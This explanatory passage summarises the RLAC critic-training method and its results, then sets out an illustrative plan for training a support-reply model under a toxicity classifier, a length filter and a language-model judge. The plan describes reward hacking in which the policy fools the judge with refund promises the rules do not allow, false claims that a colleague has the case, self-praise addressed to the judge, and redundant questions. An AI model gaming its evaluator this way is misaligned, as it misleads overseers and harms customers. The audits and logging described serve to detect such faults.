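In debate, a persuasive but false critique can win. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that rewards the critic only when an external check confirms the fault. For a biography, the critic picks one statement that is probably false, and a program called FactScore checks it against Wikipedia. The critic gets 1 and the writer 0 if the statement is false, and the writer gets 1 if it is true. Both models then train on the results.

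The table shows eight-sentence biographies by Qwen3-8B. One baseline checks every statement, and the other trains on a reward model's score.

| Training | Correct facts | False facts | Share correct (FactScore) | Checks during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 0.653 | – |
| Reward model | 23.3 | 8.9 | 0.723 | – |
| Every statement checked | 25.1 | 3.8 | 0.867 | 439,000 |
| RLAC | 24.3 | 3.0 | 0.889 | 77,000 |

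Training with RLAC left a third as many false facts as training with the reward model, and it needed fewer than a fifth as many checks as the exhaustive method. However, FactScore both supplied the checks and measured the result, so the table can't show whether the policy exploits FactScore's errors.

Wu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct to write programs, while the critic proposed test cases likely to make each program fail. RLAC raised the average score over several benchmarks from 55.1 to 56.6, compared with 55.9 for training on a fixed set of tests and 55.3 for training with a reward model. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, training with the reward model lowered the score from 91.5 to 89.0, while RLAC raised it to 93.3.

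The critic has to keep learning. When Wu and colleagues froze it, the share of its test cases that exposed a real bug fell from 42.3% to 33.9% in three rounds, because the policy adapted to its predictable tests. In the biography task, a smaller policy got a slightly higher FactScore with a frozen critic than with a learning one (0.825 versus 0.817), but partly because it wrote less. Its number of correct facts fell from 19.6 to 17.8 with the frozen critic and rose to 21.6 with the learning one.

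RLAC is only as good as its external check. When random verdicts replaced FactScore's, the policy became slightly less accurate than it was before training. The critic also can't expose a fault that the check doesn't cover, such as a condescending tone or an important event missing from a biography.

### A plan for a support-reply model

Suppose a company wants to train a language model to answer customers' support tickets. A toxicity classifier rejects replies that score above 0.5, a filter rejects replies over 150 words, and a language model behind an API labels each reply YES or NO for whether it solves the problem. All numbers in this plan are illustrative.

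**Choosing the estimator.** A score-function estimator is the best choice for all three parts.

| Part | Share of starting replies that pass | Why a score-function estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity classifier | 99% | There is little left to gain from the classifier's gradient |
| Length filter | 80% | Most groups already contain both short and long replies |
| Language-model judge | 40% | The API gives no gradient, and a surrogate would add its own errors |

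The reward is the product of the three verdicts. If it were their sum, "Thank you for contacting us!" would get two points out of three. If the verdicts are independent, about 32% of the starting replies pass all three checks, and with eight replies per ticket, about 95% of the groups contain both passing and failing replies. The developers use the leave-one-out baseline. If nearly all starting replies were too long, they would first train with a penalty that grows with every extra word, so that the policy could learn from small improvements.

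The audit starts with the language-model judge because it is the easiest of the three to fool. Support staff label 400 of the starting policy's replies and list the faults that the judge accepted. The developers then sample 4,000 replies to measure how often each fault occurs, and calculate its exposure for 512 replies per step.

| Fault | Share of replies | Judge accepts | Rewarded per step |
|---|---|---|---|
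| Promises a refund that the rules don't allow | 3% | 70% | 10.8 |
| Claims that a colleague is already handling the case | 0.8% | 90% | 3.7 |
| Tells the judge that the reply is excellent | None in 4,000 | 95% | Probably below 0.4 |

The false refunds are the most urgent problem, although the judge is easier to fool with self-praise. A KL penalty won't remove the false refunds. At α = 0.3, the best policy would pass about 93% of the time, but about 7% of its accepted replies would still contain one of the first two faults, the same share as before training. The developers therefore add rules that compare every promised refund with the customer's account and every claimed handover with the ticket's history. They also delete any text addressed to the judge. They then repeat the audit and keep the KL penalty to protect against faults they haven't found.

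**Logging.** Every 50 steps, the developers save the policy, let it answer the same 300 test tickets, and record:

- the pass rate for each of the three parts, so that a gain in one can't hide a loss in another
- the verdicts of a reference judge from a different company, which can see the customer's account
- the share of newly accepted replies that the reference judge rejects
- the frequency of each known fault, the average length and the number of refusals
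- the share of replies with a toxicity score between 0.4 and 0.5, just below the cut-off
- the KL divergence and the size of the gradient

Someone also reads 30 of the highest-scoring replies.

The developers stop training after two checkpoints without a new high score from the reference judge, following the earlier rule. They also stop if a known fault becomes five percentage points more common, or if the same new fault appears in more than 3 of the 30 replies.

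Suppose the training reward rises from 0.62 at step 150 to 0.70 at step 200 and 0.75 at step 250, while the reference judge's pass rate stays nearly flat at 0.51, 0.51 and 0.50. The developers stop training at step 250. In 9 of the 30 replies, the policy asks for details the customer has already given, which the training judge apparently scores as thoroughness. The developers go back to step 150, add a rule against such questions, repeat the audit and resume training.

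If the new run doesn't beat the old reference pass rate by more than about 0.06, the margin of error with 300 tickets, the team keeps the policy from step 150. Before releasing it, support staff compare 200 of its replies with the starting model's, without knowing which is which. A 60% preference for the new replies would have a margin of error of about seven points, so it would be unlikely to be due to chance.
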